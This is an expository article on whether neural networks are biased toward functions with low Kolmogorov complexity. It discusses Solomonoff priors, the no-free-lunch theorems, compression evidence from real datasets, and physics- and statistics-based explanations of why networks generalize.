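# Do neural networks share a universal bias toward low Kolmogorov complexity?

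## What does it mean to say that neural networks prefer simple functions?

In machine learning, a simplicity bias is a preference for functions that score low on some stated measure of complexity. Several research groups hold that neural networks are biased toward low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. They also hold that real-world data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity. If both claims are right, they would explain why the same kind of model works on images, text and tabular data, even though the no-free-lunch theorems show that all learning methods do equally well on unseen examples when averaged over all possible problems.

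### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic units, and outputs an answer, such as the label "cat". Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule, called the activation function, to the sum. The designer chooses the architecture, which consists of the layers, the connections and the activation function. The same architecture can compute different functions depending on its weights.

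Random initialization sets a network's weights before training by drawing them from a simple probability distribution, usually a bell curve centred on zero. Training then adjusts the weights, mostly by some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD takes a small batch of labelled examples, measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, changes each weight slightly in the direction that would shrink the gap, and repeats with the next batch. The goal is generalization, meaning correct answers on examples that were not in the training set.

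Neural networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so it is puzzling that they generalize at all. Classical statistics predicts that such a flexible model will fit the noise in its training data and fail on new data. Networks can fail in this way. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, describe an earlier experiment in which researchers put random labels on a standard set of photographs. The networks memorized the random labels in not much more time than they took to learn the true ones.

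A Boolean function with seven binary inputs returns one binary output for each of 128 possible input patterns, so there are 2^128 such functions, roughly 3 × 10^38. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained small networks on 64 of the patterns and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would get half the test patterns right on average. The networks did much better than that when the target function was regular, so they must favor some of the fitting functions over others. This preference is usually called inductive bias.

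### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs x. (Another language gives other lengths, a difficulty for later.)

The fifteen-character Python program `print("01"*500)` produces a string of a thousand binary digits by repeating 01 five hundred times. At eight bits per character, the program takes 120 bits, and three more characters would extend its output to a million digits. If a string instead records a thousand coin flips, almost certainly no program that produces it is much shorter than one that contains the whole string, so its Kolmogorov complexity K is about a thousand bits.

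No algorithm can compute K(x) for every string x. The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), and a file compressor finds such bounds automatically, but no general procedure can rule out a shorter program. Experimenters therefore use complexity proxies, computable quantities that stand in for K. A common one is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct phrases found while reading a string from left to right, though it may not track K closely.

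One fact about K needs no computing, only counting. Programs are themselves strings of bits, and fewer than 2^(n−k+1) of them have length n−k or less. Each prints at most one string. There are 2^n strings of length n, so the share of them that some program shortens by k bits or more is below 2^(n−k+1)/2^n. Under the uniform distribution on n-bit strings, then,

P(K(x) ≤ n−k) ≤ 2^(1−k),

which is the form that Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give it. For k = 20 the bound is about one in 524,000. Almost every string, in other words, is nearly incompressible, and the compressible ones are rare exceptions.

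The same holds for functions, since a function on a finite set of inputs can be written as a string. In the toy problem, the string is the function's 128 output bits, one for each input pattern, listed in numerical order of the inputs. The function that copies its first input gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. Nearly all of the 2^128 possible functions give strings with no pattern, like a series of coin flips, so a learner with no bias would almost always choose one of these.

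### Two priors

A network has no tastes, and "prefers" is shorthand for a statement about probability. Draw the weights of a network at random, note which function it computes, and repeat. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a draw yields the function f. Mingard and colleagues write it as

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ.

Here θ is a complete setting of the weights, P_par(θ) is the distribution used for random initialization, N(θ) is the function that the network computes with those weights, and the bracket equals 1 if that function is f and 0 otherwise. The rule that assigns a function to every setting of the weights is called the parameter-function map. Many settings produce the same function, and P(f) is the share of settings that produce f.

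So far this concerns only untrained networks, and extending it to trained ones takes a further assumption. If we drew weights at random and discarded every draw that disagreed with the training set, the remaining functions would keep their relative probabilities, so any bias in P(f) would carry over. SGD works differently, but it might reach those functions in similar proportions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), an earlier paper from Mingard's group, makes the relevance of P(f) to trained networks conditional on this. On this view, most weight settings that do well on the training data also do well on the test data, whatever the search method. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes the view in similar terms and contrasts it with a rival line of research that looks for the bias in the dynamics of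 learning.

The Solomonoff prior is a probability distribution of a different origin. Imagine feeding coin flips to a general-purpose computer as if they were a program. Any particular program of length L comes up with probability 2^(−L), so strings with short programs come out often and strings without them hardly ever. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, define the prior in this way, as the share of random programs whose output begins with x. To a good approximation that share is 2^(−K(x)). (For the probabilities to add up to no more than one, K has to count only self-delimiting programs, ones that mark their own end. This lengthens them slightly.)

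The exponent matters a good deal because about 2^K strings have complexity K, so their number doubles with every extra bit. A prior proportional to 2^(−K) cancels this growth, which gives simple and complex strings, as groups, comparable shares of the total probability. If the prior falls only as 2^(−K/2), the share of the complex strings keeps growing with K, and a hundred extra bits multiply it by 2^50, or about 10^15. Mingard and colleagues give this as the reason a bias only slightly weaker than 2^(−K) could leave complex functions with most of the probability.

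### Where the idea came from

Ray Solomonoff proposed prediction by weighted programs in 1964, and Leonid Levin later refined the mathematics. The method is an ideal standard, but no computer can carry it out because that would require knowing which programs ever finish.

In the 1990s several researchers tried to build a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity into neural networks. Schmidhuber (1997), in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*, replaced gradient descent with a search through short programs that wrote out a network's weights. *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, by Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber, later described the programs' language as assembler-like. The search scored each program by its length plus the logarithm of its running time, and tried those with low scores first. One task, which cybertronai's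 *levin-count-inputs* reproduces, was to count the ones in a 100-bit input after seeing three examples. Another was to add up the positions of the ones. A single linear unit solves that if each weight equals its own position number, but many other weight settings also fit three examples, and according to cybertronai's *levin-add-positions*, ordinary gradient descent settles on one that fails on other inputs. The correct weights have a very short program, so the search reaches them early. Schmidhuber reported generalization on such toy problems that earlier network algorithms could not match, and said that large applications were still some way off.

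In Schmidhuber's work, the simplicity came from the search. Goldblum and colleagues at New York University contrast this with their own, more surprising claim. They argue that standard models favour short programs without any special intervention. Ard Louis at Oxford has worked on the same idea since 2018 with Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard and others. The Oxford papers deal mainly with the prior over functions, while the New York group puts more weight on language models, image models and the compressibility of real data.

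### Four versions of the claim

"Neural networks prefer simple functions" can mean at least four things, each a stronger claim than the last, and evidence for a weaker claim is easily mistaken for evidence for a stronger one. The following sections test these claims in turn.

1. Networks with random weights do not produce all functions equally often.
2. The functions that they produce often score low on some complexity proxy.
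3. All common architectures favour the same functions.
4. This shared preference approximates 2^(−K).

Small networks, at least, clearly produce some functions far more often than others. Valle Pérez and colleagues took a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units and sampled its weights up to ten billion times. If all 2^128 functions had been equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have come up twice, but some came up repeatedly. A function's probability fell in inverse proportion to its frequency rank. Extended over all the functions, this rule gives a spread of about 39 orders of magnitude between the most and the least likely. Most of that spread is extrapolation, since a sample of ten billion cannot reveal probabilities far below one in ten billion, but the observed frequencies are still very uneven. This unevenness alone does not show a preference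 for simplicity, because a network could in principle favour a handful of patternless functions just as heavily.

In the same experiment, every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. More probable functions also tended to have a shorter minimal logical formula and to be less sensitive to input changes on two measures. These measures of simplicity only partly agreed with one another, and Valle Pérez and colleagues left open which best captures the regularity of real problems. Any statement of the finding therefore needs to specify whether "simple" means having low Lempel-Ziv complexity, having a short formula, or being insensitive to small input changes.

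Two architectures can each favour functions with low complexity scores and still favour different functions. One might lean toward functions that copy a single input and another toward functions that take a majority vote. Both kinds have short programs, so a test that recorded only the complexity score could miss the difference, even though that difference would determine which network learned a given task from fewer examples. Goldblum and colleagues write of the "universality of this simplicity bias" and support it with both language models and image networks, but a shared bias toward simplicity would still leave open whether the architectures favour the same functions.

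The claim about 2^(−K) is the one that would tie networks to Solomonoff's theory, and it requires probabilities to fall at a specific rate as complexity rises. Mingard and colleagues built a network that broke this law by widening the spread of its initial weights. On their estimate, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But complex functions are so much more numerous that random draws from this network gave mostly complex ones, and after training it did markedly worse on simple targets than a network with the usual spread. Its functions were unequally probable and the favoured ones had low complexity scores, but it did not follow the 2^(−K) law. The group does state the law for the network with the usual spread, as P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f)), but the K in its measurements is a Lempel-Ziv score, written without a distinguishing mark to simplify the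 notation. Whether the formula holds for Kolmogorov complexity itself depends on how good that proxy is.

A prior close to 2^(−K) must also give relatively high probability to every function with a short program, and there is evidence that the prior of neural networks does not. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved that random deep networks tend to compute functions whose output stays the same under large changes to the input. Such functions are simple by many measures, but De Palma and colleagues note that many other simple functions are unlikely to appear. For example, parity, which reports whether the number of ones in the input is odd, has a one-line program, but its output flips whenever any one input bit does. Goldblum and colleagues themselves point out that transformers, the architecture behind current language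 models, spend a bounded amount of computation on each input and so cannot carry out many short algorithms.

Networks that run the same layers repeatedly, with an unbounded memory, do not have this last limit. For a class of them, Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that the smallest total weight size needed to compute a function f grows in proportion to K(f)/log K(f). This result covers only the network with the smallest total weight size for each function, so it doesn't show which functions randomly drawn networks tend to compute. When Musat let the networks grow without limit and drew each weight independently, either almost none of them had small weights overall or almost none ever produced an output. He concludes that ordinary distributions over weights seem unlikely to reproduce the Solomonoff prior, and calls the result partial. Ebtekar and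 colleagues argue that a good general-purpose learner needs a bias like Solomonoff's, but they also treat it as unsettled whether the bias found in networks extends to all short programs.

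## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general-purpose learner?

Two results in supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) are called no-free-lunch theorems. One concerns a learner's average performance over all possible problems, and the other concerns the worst problem for a given learner. People often cite both to argue that every domain needs its own specially designed method. If that were right, a single bias toward simple functions could not explain why one kind of network succeeds on so many kinds of data.

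### The average over all labelings

In these theorems a learner is any rule that takes a set of labelled examples and returns a label for every other possible input. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, and Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that no such rule beats another on unseen inputs when all problems count equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the precise form. With two labels, and whatever the distribution of the inputs,

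E_f E_S [error of A(S) on inputs outside S] = 1/2.

Here S is the training set, A(S) is the classifier that learner A returns after seeing S, and f is the true labeling, drawn uniformly from all possible ones. The equation holds for every A. (It also holds in a version with noisy labels.)

An example with three inputs, a, b and c, shows why. Suppose the training set contains only a, with label 1. Four labelings of the three inputs agree with that label. The table compares a learner that gives b and c the same label as a with one that gives them the opposite label.

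| True labels of a, b, c | Error of the "same label" learner on b and c | Error of the "opposite label" learner on b and c |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Any other rule for b and c also gets both right in one row, both wrong in another, and one right in each of the remaining two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald work through a similar case in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will taste good, using only the earlier mornings. There are 128 possible prediction rules and eight possible histories. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

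Drawing a labeling uniformly is the same as flipping a fair coin for each input, so the label of input a carries no information about the labels of b and c. The whole proof depends on this independence. With ten labels instead of two, every learner gets nine in ten wrong on average, according to the version of the theorem in Lattimore and Hutter's *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011).

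Schaffer called the result a conservation law, because good performance in some situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert's best-known illustration compares cross-validation with "anti-cross-validation". Both procedures hold back part of the labelled data and train several learners on the rest, but cross-validation keeps the learner that does best on the held-back part, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. Loosely speaking, each procedure beats the other on equally many problems. This tie holds when every wrong label counts equally, but Wolpert noted in an earlier working paper that under some other scoring rules, such as squared error, some learners are better than others before any data arrive.

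### A failure for every learner

The other theorem comes from a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David and does not average over problems. It covers any learner that chooses between two labels and trains on m examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. For each such learner, there is a distribution of labelled inputs on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The error counts all inputs, including those in the training set. Some function labels that distribution perfectly, so a learner that happened to return that function would make no mistakes on the same task. Hirata (2025) formalized the proof in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* and summarizes the theorem as the absence of a universal learner.

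The proof uses the coin flips again, but only as a tool. There are 2m equally likely inputs, and the training set covers at most half of them. On the rest, the learner is wrong half the time, averaged over all labelings, so its average error is at least 1/4. At least one labeling must therefore give an expected error of 1/4 or more. For that labeling, the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, as lecture notes from the University of British Columbia show. If the probability were lower, the expected error would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4.

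This theorem is a weaker objection to a general-purpose learner than it seems. It guarantees that every learner does badly on at least one task, but that task may be a patternless labeling that nobody would ever need to learn. As Goldblum and colleagues point out, a learner's failures on problems that never arise do no harm. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends, as with the first theorem, on which problems do arise.

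### The same limit in terms of compression

Goldblum and colleagues derived a third version that uses Kolmogorov complexity. Let X be a list of n inputs and Y the list of their labels, each from one of C classes. K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when given X. Let p be a classifier that assigns each input x a probability p(y|x) for every label y. Its cross entropy, CE(p), is the average of −ln p(y|x) over the true labels in the dataset, in nats. A classifier that gives every class equal probability has a cross entropy of ln C, or 0.69 for two classes.

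The first step turns the classifier into a compressor. A method called arithmetic coding gives probable labels short codes and improbable ones long codes, at a cost of about −log₂ p(y|x) bits per label. A classifier that always gives the true label a probability of 0.9 needs about 0.15 bits for each, where a plain list of two-class labels needs one. For the whole list,

K(Y|X, p) ≤ n·CE(p)/ln 2 + 2.

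Whoever decodes the labels also needs the classifier, so its description has to go into the program:

K(Y|X) ≤ K(Y|X, p) + K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c.

The term 2 log₂ K(p) counts the bits that mark where the description of p ends, and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language. For any classifier, good or bad, the two lines together give an upper bound on the complexity of the labels.

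Now suppose that the labels are uniformly random. By the same counting argument as for strings, very few of the C^n possible lists have short programs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

K(Y|X) > n log₂ C − log₂(1/δ) − 3.

The labels cannot be both this complex and cheap to code. Putting the inequalities together and absorbing the small constants into c gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

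CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2/n) · (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c).

For one million random binary labels and a classifier with a 100,000-bit description, the logarithmic term is 33 bits, and even a δ of one in a million adds only 20. The bracket is therefore close to 100,000, and the cross entropy is at least about 0.62 nats, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A classifier of this size could still, in principle, label up to about 68 percent of the examples correctly by using its bits to memorize labels. With a hundred million labels and the same classifier, the ceiling drops to about 52 percent.

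The theorem covers every classifier at once, including one fitted to these labels, because the counting step involves only the labels. It therefore limits how well a small classifier can fit data it has already seen, whereas Wolpert's theorem is about unseen data. Networks that memorize random labels do not contradict this limit, because a network that reproduces a million coin flips perfectly must take about a million bits to describe.

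The new version also explains why learning fails. Its first two inequalities hold for any dataset, so no small classifier can fit nearly incompressible labels well, whatever process produced them. In the uniform case, almost all labelings are nearly incompressible. The derivation does not show that compressible labels can be learned, since they may have a short program that no practical learner would find.

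### Why average uniformly?

Critics of the averaging theorem mostly accept the mathematics but object to the uniform distribution. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of a sequence of one million 1s. If all continuations are equally likely, the next element is as likely to be a 0 as a 1, and more evidence would not change that. Rao, Gordon and Spears made the same objection in 1995, in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*. They accepted Schaffer's law but argued that summing performance over all problems, regardless of how probable each is, matters "only in a uniformly random universe".

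Wolpert knew the objection, and he never claimed that all learners do equally well in practice. He asked what one can prove without assumptions about the problems. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, he answered that anyone who drops the uniform weighting could choose weights that favour learner B as easily as weights that favour learner A, and that the two tie again when averaged over all possible weightings. He concluded that users of a learner have to prove that the real distribution of problems suits it, and that without such a proof they have no formal justification for using it.

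Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the uniform average up a level, where it needs an equally strong defence. They also doubt that a probability distribution over all learning problems has a definite meaning. If it represents a rational person's degrees of belief, philosophers and statisticians have long abandoned the idea that the uniform choice is neutral. If it represents physical chances, Wolpert needs to explain what those chances are. Their reply undermines the claim that all learners are equivalent, but it does not single out any other distribution as the right one.

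Lattimore and Hutter cite an earlier proof that all learners also perform equally well on average under some non-uniform distributions, if those distributions have certain symmetries. So a defender of simplicity has to do more than reject the uniform distribution. They have to name a particular alternative and show that some learners outperform others under it.

### A free lunch on compressible problems

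Lattimore and Hutter propose the Solomonoff prior instead, and they prove two results about it. The first is that a free lunch exists. Let the inputs be all strings of n bits, and let the learner see the labels of all but k of them. If every label it has seen is 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. The function that gives 1 everywhere has a short program, so its prior probability stays above some fixed value however large n becomes. Functions that give 1 on the training set but 0 on at least one of the k unseen inputs become ever less probable as n grows. For large n, the learner therefore gains more on the constant function than it can lose on these other functions. On all other training data it can be designed to do no worse than chance, so its average error falls below one half. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak", since the whole advantage comes from a single pattern.

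Their second result is much stronger. It concerns a learner that returns the simplest function consistent with all the training labels, where "simplest" refers to a close relative of K derived from the Solomonoff prior. Suppose that a biased coin decides which of the n inputs go into the training set, each with a small probability θ. If the inputs themselves are simple to describe, the error on the remaining ones is then below roughly

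2K(f)/(nθ),

which is twice the complexity of the true function divided by the number of training examples. For a function with a 500-bit program and 100,000 training examples out of a million inputs, that is about 1 percent. (The full bound contains constants of perhaps 100 to 500 bits each, which could add up to about another percentage point.) For a patternless function K(f) is close to n, the bound exceeds 1, and it guarantees nothing.

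This bound applies to each function separately, so it requires no assumption about how often simple problems occur. It is also consistent with Schaffer's conservation law, because a learner can do well on every compressible problem and still do no better than chance on average across all problems. Among Boolean functions with seven inputs, fewer than one in 524,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than its 128-bit table of outputs. A learner that made no mistakes on these functions would have to do worse than chance on the others, but on average by less than one part in a million.

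The result assumes that inputs and labels come from finite sets, that each input has one fixed label without noise, and that the training inputs are representative of the whole input set. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the last condition with the 16 four-bit inputs, each labeled with its first bit. If the training set is the first eight inputs in numerical order, all its labels are 0. The simplest consistent function is then probably the constant 0, which gets every remaining input wrong. A random selection of inputs would very likely have revealed the pattern.

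The most serious limitation is that no computer can run this learner, because finding the simplest consistent function requires computing a quantity that, like K, is uncomputable. Lattimore and Hutter suggest file compressors as a stand-in. Their proof shows that a universal bias toward simplicity is coherent and would work on structured problems, but it does not cover any learner used in practice.

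They also concede that the preference for simplicity is itself a bias toward certain problems, but they call it universal because it doesn't favour one kind of structured problem over another.

### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider the search for a better distribution over problems misguided because it repeats a mistake in David Hume's argument about induction. Hume held that all reasoning from past to future assumes that nature is uniform, and that only reasoning from past experience could support this assumption, which would be circular. Justifying a general postulate that the world is friendly to learning would be circular in the same way. Following several philosophers of science, they argue that each inductive inference relies on its own local assumptions rather than on a single postulate of this sort.

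Many standard methods, they point out, need two inputs: the data and a model, which is a class F of candidate classifiers that expresses the user's assumptions. Empirical risk minimization, for instance, picks the classifier in F with the fewest errors on the training set. For a finite class and n examples drawn independently from one distribution, its expected error exceeds that of the best classifier in F by at most

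√(ln|F| / (2n)),

whatever that distribution is. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the margin is about 2.6 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the classifier with the most training errors, comes equally close to the worst one in F. So relative to a given class there is a clear reason to prefer the first method. That reason still depends on an assumption about the data, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. If new examples came from a different distribution than the training set, few errors in training would guarantee nothing about them.

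Wolpert's result that the two methods tie is consistent with this. When labels are uniformly random and there is enough data for the margin to be small, the best and worst classifiers in F both have an error close to one half, so coming close to the best gives no advantage.

In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's account, the no-free-lunch theorems support only the more modest claim that no learner that takes only data as input does well in every situation in which some other such learner does well. Once the class F is fixed, the method and F together form a learner of this kind, with a bias that excludes some learnable problems. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) applies the same reasoning to simplicity. It holds that neither a model nor a preference for simple hypotheses has a justification that covers all situations, but that the preference can still be justified relative to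 a model.

Goldblum and colleagues rely on a guarantee of this relative kind when they argue that computers could take over the choice of model from human experts. If a procedure compares 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples, then with probability above 99 percent, the chosen model's error on those examples is within 3.4 percentage points of its error on new data. Trying very many models therefore carries little risk of picking one that did well only by chance. But if none of the 100 million suits the problem, the procedure will still choose a poor one.

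Neural networks fit this scheme badly, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. The class of all functions that a large network can compute is far too big to express a useful assumption. In practice SGD reaches only a small part of that class, made up of networks that are simple in some sense, for instance because their weights can be stored at low precision without losing accuracy. The bias lies partly in the architecture and partly in the training method, and no user has written it down as a model. A guarantee relative to a model is of little help until someone identifies that model.

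The no-free-lunch theorems average uniformly over all possible problems, and without that average they do not rule out the simplicity claim. Goldblum and colleagues go further and write that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions of which biases to build into models. This overstates the case, because a learner still needs some bias. Low Kolmogorov complexity is only one candidate. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. It makes no use of program length, yet it also beats chance wherever nearby inputs tend to share a label. The success of networks on many different tasks is therefore compatible with several explanations.

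Lattimore and Hutter's learner prefers short programs by construction. These theorems don't settle whether networks have a similar preference, which has to be tested by experiment. A match between networks and real problems also requires the problems to have compressible labels. Goldblum and colleagues' coding inequality gives a way to test this. If a classifier beats guessing by enough that it saves more bits in encoding the labels than its own description takes up, then the labels have a shorter program than a plain list.

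## Are real datasets simple in the required sense?

Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that real data have low Kolmogorov complexity. They compressed whole datasets with an ordinary file compressor and used trained networks to compress the labels alone.

### Compressing text and audio

Goldblum and colleagues compressed Amazon Review Full (product reviews) and LibriSpeech (recorded speech) with bzip2, a standard compressor. They then shuffled each dataset and compressed it again. The sizes below include the decompression program, so they are upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity.

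| Dataset | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Review Full (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech (audio) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

If all possible datasets of the same length were equally likely, the probability of such small compressed sizes would be below 10^(−1,292,913,987) for the reviews and 10^(−47,632,711,550) for the speech.

The shuffled versions control for wasteful file formats. A text file typically uses eight bits for every letter, although "e" is far more common than "z", so a compressor can shrink the file without detecting any words. Shuffling keeps these frequencies but destroys the order. It more than doubled the compressed size of the reviews, so much of their compressibility comes from order. The compressed speech grew by only 16 percent, but that may be due to the compressor, since bzip2 exploits repeated stretches of bytes, which sound recordings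 seldom contain.

The tiny probabilities mostly reflect the size of the files. By the counting bound, every bit saved halves the probability, so shrinking a one-gigabyte file by 1 percent gives a probability below 10^(−24,000,000). A record of a million flips of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time compresses by about 3 percent, which is enough to reject uniform randomness at roughly 10^(−8,700). Yet someone who has seen half of the flips can't expect to predict the rest with more than 60 percent accuracy.

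Uniform randomness is therefore a very weak hypothesis to test against. Rejecting it rules out the assumption behind the averaging theorem, but a dataset can be far from random and still have enormous complexity. The upper bound for the reviews is more than three billion bits, and their true complexity could be close to that or far below it. Goldblum and colleagues expect it to be far below and call their bounds "likely very loose", but no compressor can establish how loose they are.

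### Compressing labels

In supervised learning, the relevant quantity is K(Y|X), the complexity of the labels given the inputs. Goldblum and colleagues bounded it with the label-coding inequality from the no-free-lunch argument. Their total includes the encoded labels, the description of the network, and the program code.

For tables from OpenML, a public repository, they first discarded rows until all classes were equally common. Without this step, a table in which 95 percent of the rows share one label would compress to less than a third of its plain length before any learning. They then trained a network with two hidden layers of 192 units. Storing its tens of thousands of weights at full precision would take more bits than the labels of many tables, so they used a method that some of them had published in 2022. Training starts from random weights that a short program can regenerate, and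 can change them only within a random subspace of 250 to 2,000 dimensions. At most 2,000 numbers, each rounded to one of a few values, then describe the whole network. For the image datasets, they used a nine-layer convolutional network and 2,000 to 5,000 numbers.

The image datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. A plain list of labels for the 50,000 training images takes about 166,000 bits for CIFAR-10 and 332,000 for CIFAR-100. The program code took about 2.5 KB, or 20,000 bits. With everything counted, including the code, the networks compressed the labels of both image datasets and most of the tables to well below the size of the plain list. The other tables may still have simple labels. With two balanced classes, each label takes one bit, so the code alone is as long as a list of 20,000 labels, and the method cannot compress a smaller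 table, however regular it is.

How much the labels can be compressed depends heavily on the coding method. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) have the sender transmit the first few labels uncompressed, train a network on them, use its predictions to encode the next batch, and retrain on everything sent so far. The receiver has the inputs and repeats the same training, so the weights don't have to be sent. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this took 4,100 bits, about 2 percent of the uncompressed length and a sixth of the length of a variational code, which does include the weights. A bound on K(Y|X) must also include the training program, which at 2.5 KB would be almost five times as long as the encoded labels.

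All these methods detect only regularities that the chosen network can learn. A program of a few hundred bytes can produce the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, but bzip2 cannot shorten that output, and a network trained on it does no better than guessing. Labels that a network does compress also suit that network, so the test can't separate the simplicity of the data from their match with networks.

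### Inputs, labels and rules

The bzip2 test and the label test measure different things, and neither result implies the other. Researchers who put random labels on photographs left the images as compressible as before but raised K(Y|X) to almost its maximum. The reverse is just as easy to arrange. Pictures of television static are incompressible, but if each one's label records whether its top left pixel is bright, the labels have a one-line program. A classifier needs simple labels given the inputs, so the compressibility of reviews and speech is at best indirect evidence that tasks defined on them are learnable. (It is more direct evidence for a language model, which has to predict the text itself.)

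Labels can also have high complexity even when the rule behind them is simple. Suppose the rule is a 500-bit program that assigns one of two labels to each of a million inputs, and an annotator then flips one label in ten at random. K(Y|X) is now about 469,000 bits, nearly all of which specify which labels were flipped. With ten million inputs it would be about 4.7 million bits, while the rule would still take 500. A learner that found the rule would agree with 90 percent of the labels, which is the most anyone could predict.

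The simplicity that matters most for generalization is the rule's simplicity relative to the number of training examples. Lattimore and Hutter's error bound has this form, though it assumes noiseless labels. The label test comes closer to measuring the rule's simplicity than bzip2 does, because it counts the description of the network separately from the leftover bits. But this separation is imprecise, because the leftover bits include both noise and any regularity the network missed.

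### The argument from physics

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) propose in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that real data are simple because simple physical laws produce them. Their example is a function that tells cats from dogs in one-megapixel greyscale images, which has to assign a probability to each of 256^1,000,000 possible images. A table of those probabilities would have far more entries than the universe has atoms, yet networks with only thousands or millions of weights do such tasks well. Such networks can approximate only a minute fraction of all functions well. Lin and colleagues argue that the laws of physics confine the data people care about to a similarly minute fraction, and that the two fractions largely coincide.

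Their argument concerns p(x|y), the probability of an image x given a class y, such as "cat". They write −ln p(x|y), which physicists would call an energy, as a polynomial in the pixel values. For a million pixels, a general polynomial of degree two has about 500 billion coefficients. Physical systems are usually local, meaning each part interacts only with its neighbours. If each pixel interacts only with the four next to it, about four million coefficients remain. If the interactions are also the same everywhere in the image, five are enough: a constant, and one coefficient each for a pixel's value, its square, and its products with a horizontal and a vertical neighbour.

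Networks can approximate such polynomials with few units, because four hidden units can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy. A classifier needs the reverse probability, p(y|x), which is usually harder to describe directly, but a standard output layer can use Bayes' theorem to compute it from p(x|y) and the frequency of each class.

The argument is most convincing for systems like magnets, where physicists can write down the polynomial, but nobody has written one for photographs of cats. Simple laws also don't guarantee simple data. The molecules of a gas obey short equations, but their positions also depend on their initial state, which can take as many bits to describe as the positions themselves.

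*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis, names locality and compositionality (building wholes out of parts) as the two principles that matter most for deep learning. Locality is a much narrower property than having a short program. Parity, for example, has a short program but is not local.

### Correlations in images

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, agree that facts about the world explain why networks generalize, but they look for them in the statistics of images. They begin with photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took in a New Jersey state park in the 1990s. Ruderman and Bialek measured how strongly brightness varies at each spatial frequency k, which is high for fine detail and low for large shapes. The strength, or power, followed

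S(k) = A / k^(2−η), with η = 0.19,

so each doubling of the frequency cut it by a factor of about 3.5. For uncorrelated noise it would be the same at every frequency. A power law like this has no preferred scale, which means that zooming in or out leaves the statistics unchanged. Turning every pixel pure black or pure white moved η only to 0.20.

Ruderman explained the law by modelling an image as randomly placed, overlapping cardboard cut-outs, each of a random shade. Brightness is constant within a cut-out and jumps at its edges. If the apparent sizes of the cut-outs follow a power law, so do the correlations between pixels. Noam Levi and Yaron Oz later found power laws in the correlations of standard image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10.

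Correlated pixels are partly predictable from one another, so these findings help explain why images compress, but they don't show that images have low complexity. A program that outputs one of Ruderman's artificial scenes has to list the random position, size and shade of every visible cut-out. Levi and Oz also reproduced the same power law in random Gaussian data, which contain no objects.

Batterman and Woodward stress that the power law also can't explain how a network tells cats from dogs. They argue that classification requires correlations among three or more pixels. In MNIST, statistics of pixel triples separated the numerals visibly better than statistics of pairs. Batterman and Woodward expect the functions that networks learn from such correlations to be "quite complicated", and they deny that any single ordering of hypotheses by simplicity could predict generalization in every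 domain. On their account, training favours smooth functions, which suits images because brightness changes little within an object. Tabular data lack that smoothness, and networks do considerably worse on them than methods based on decision trees.

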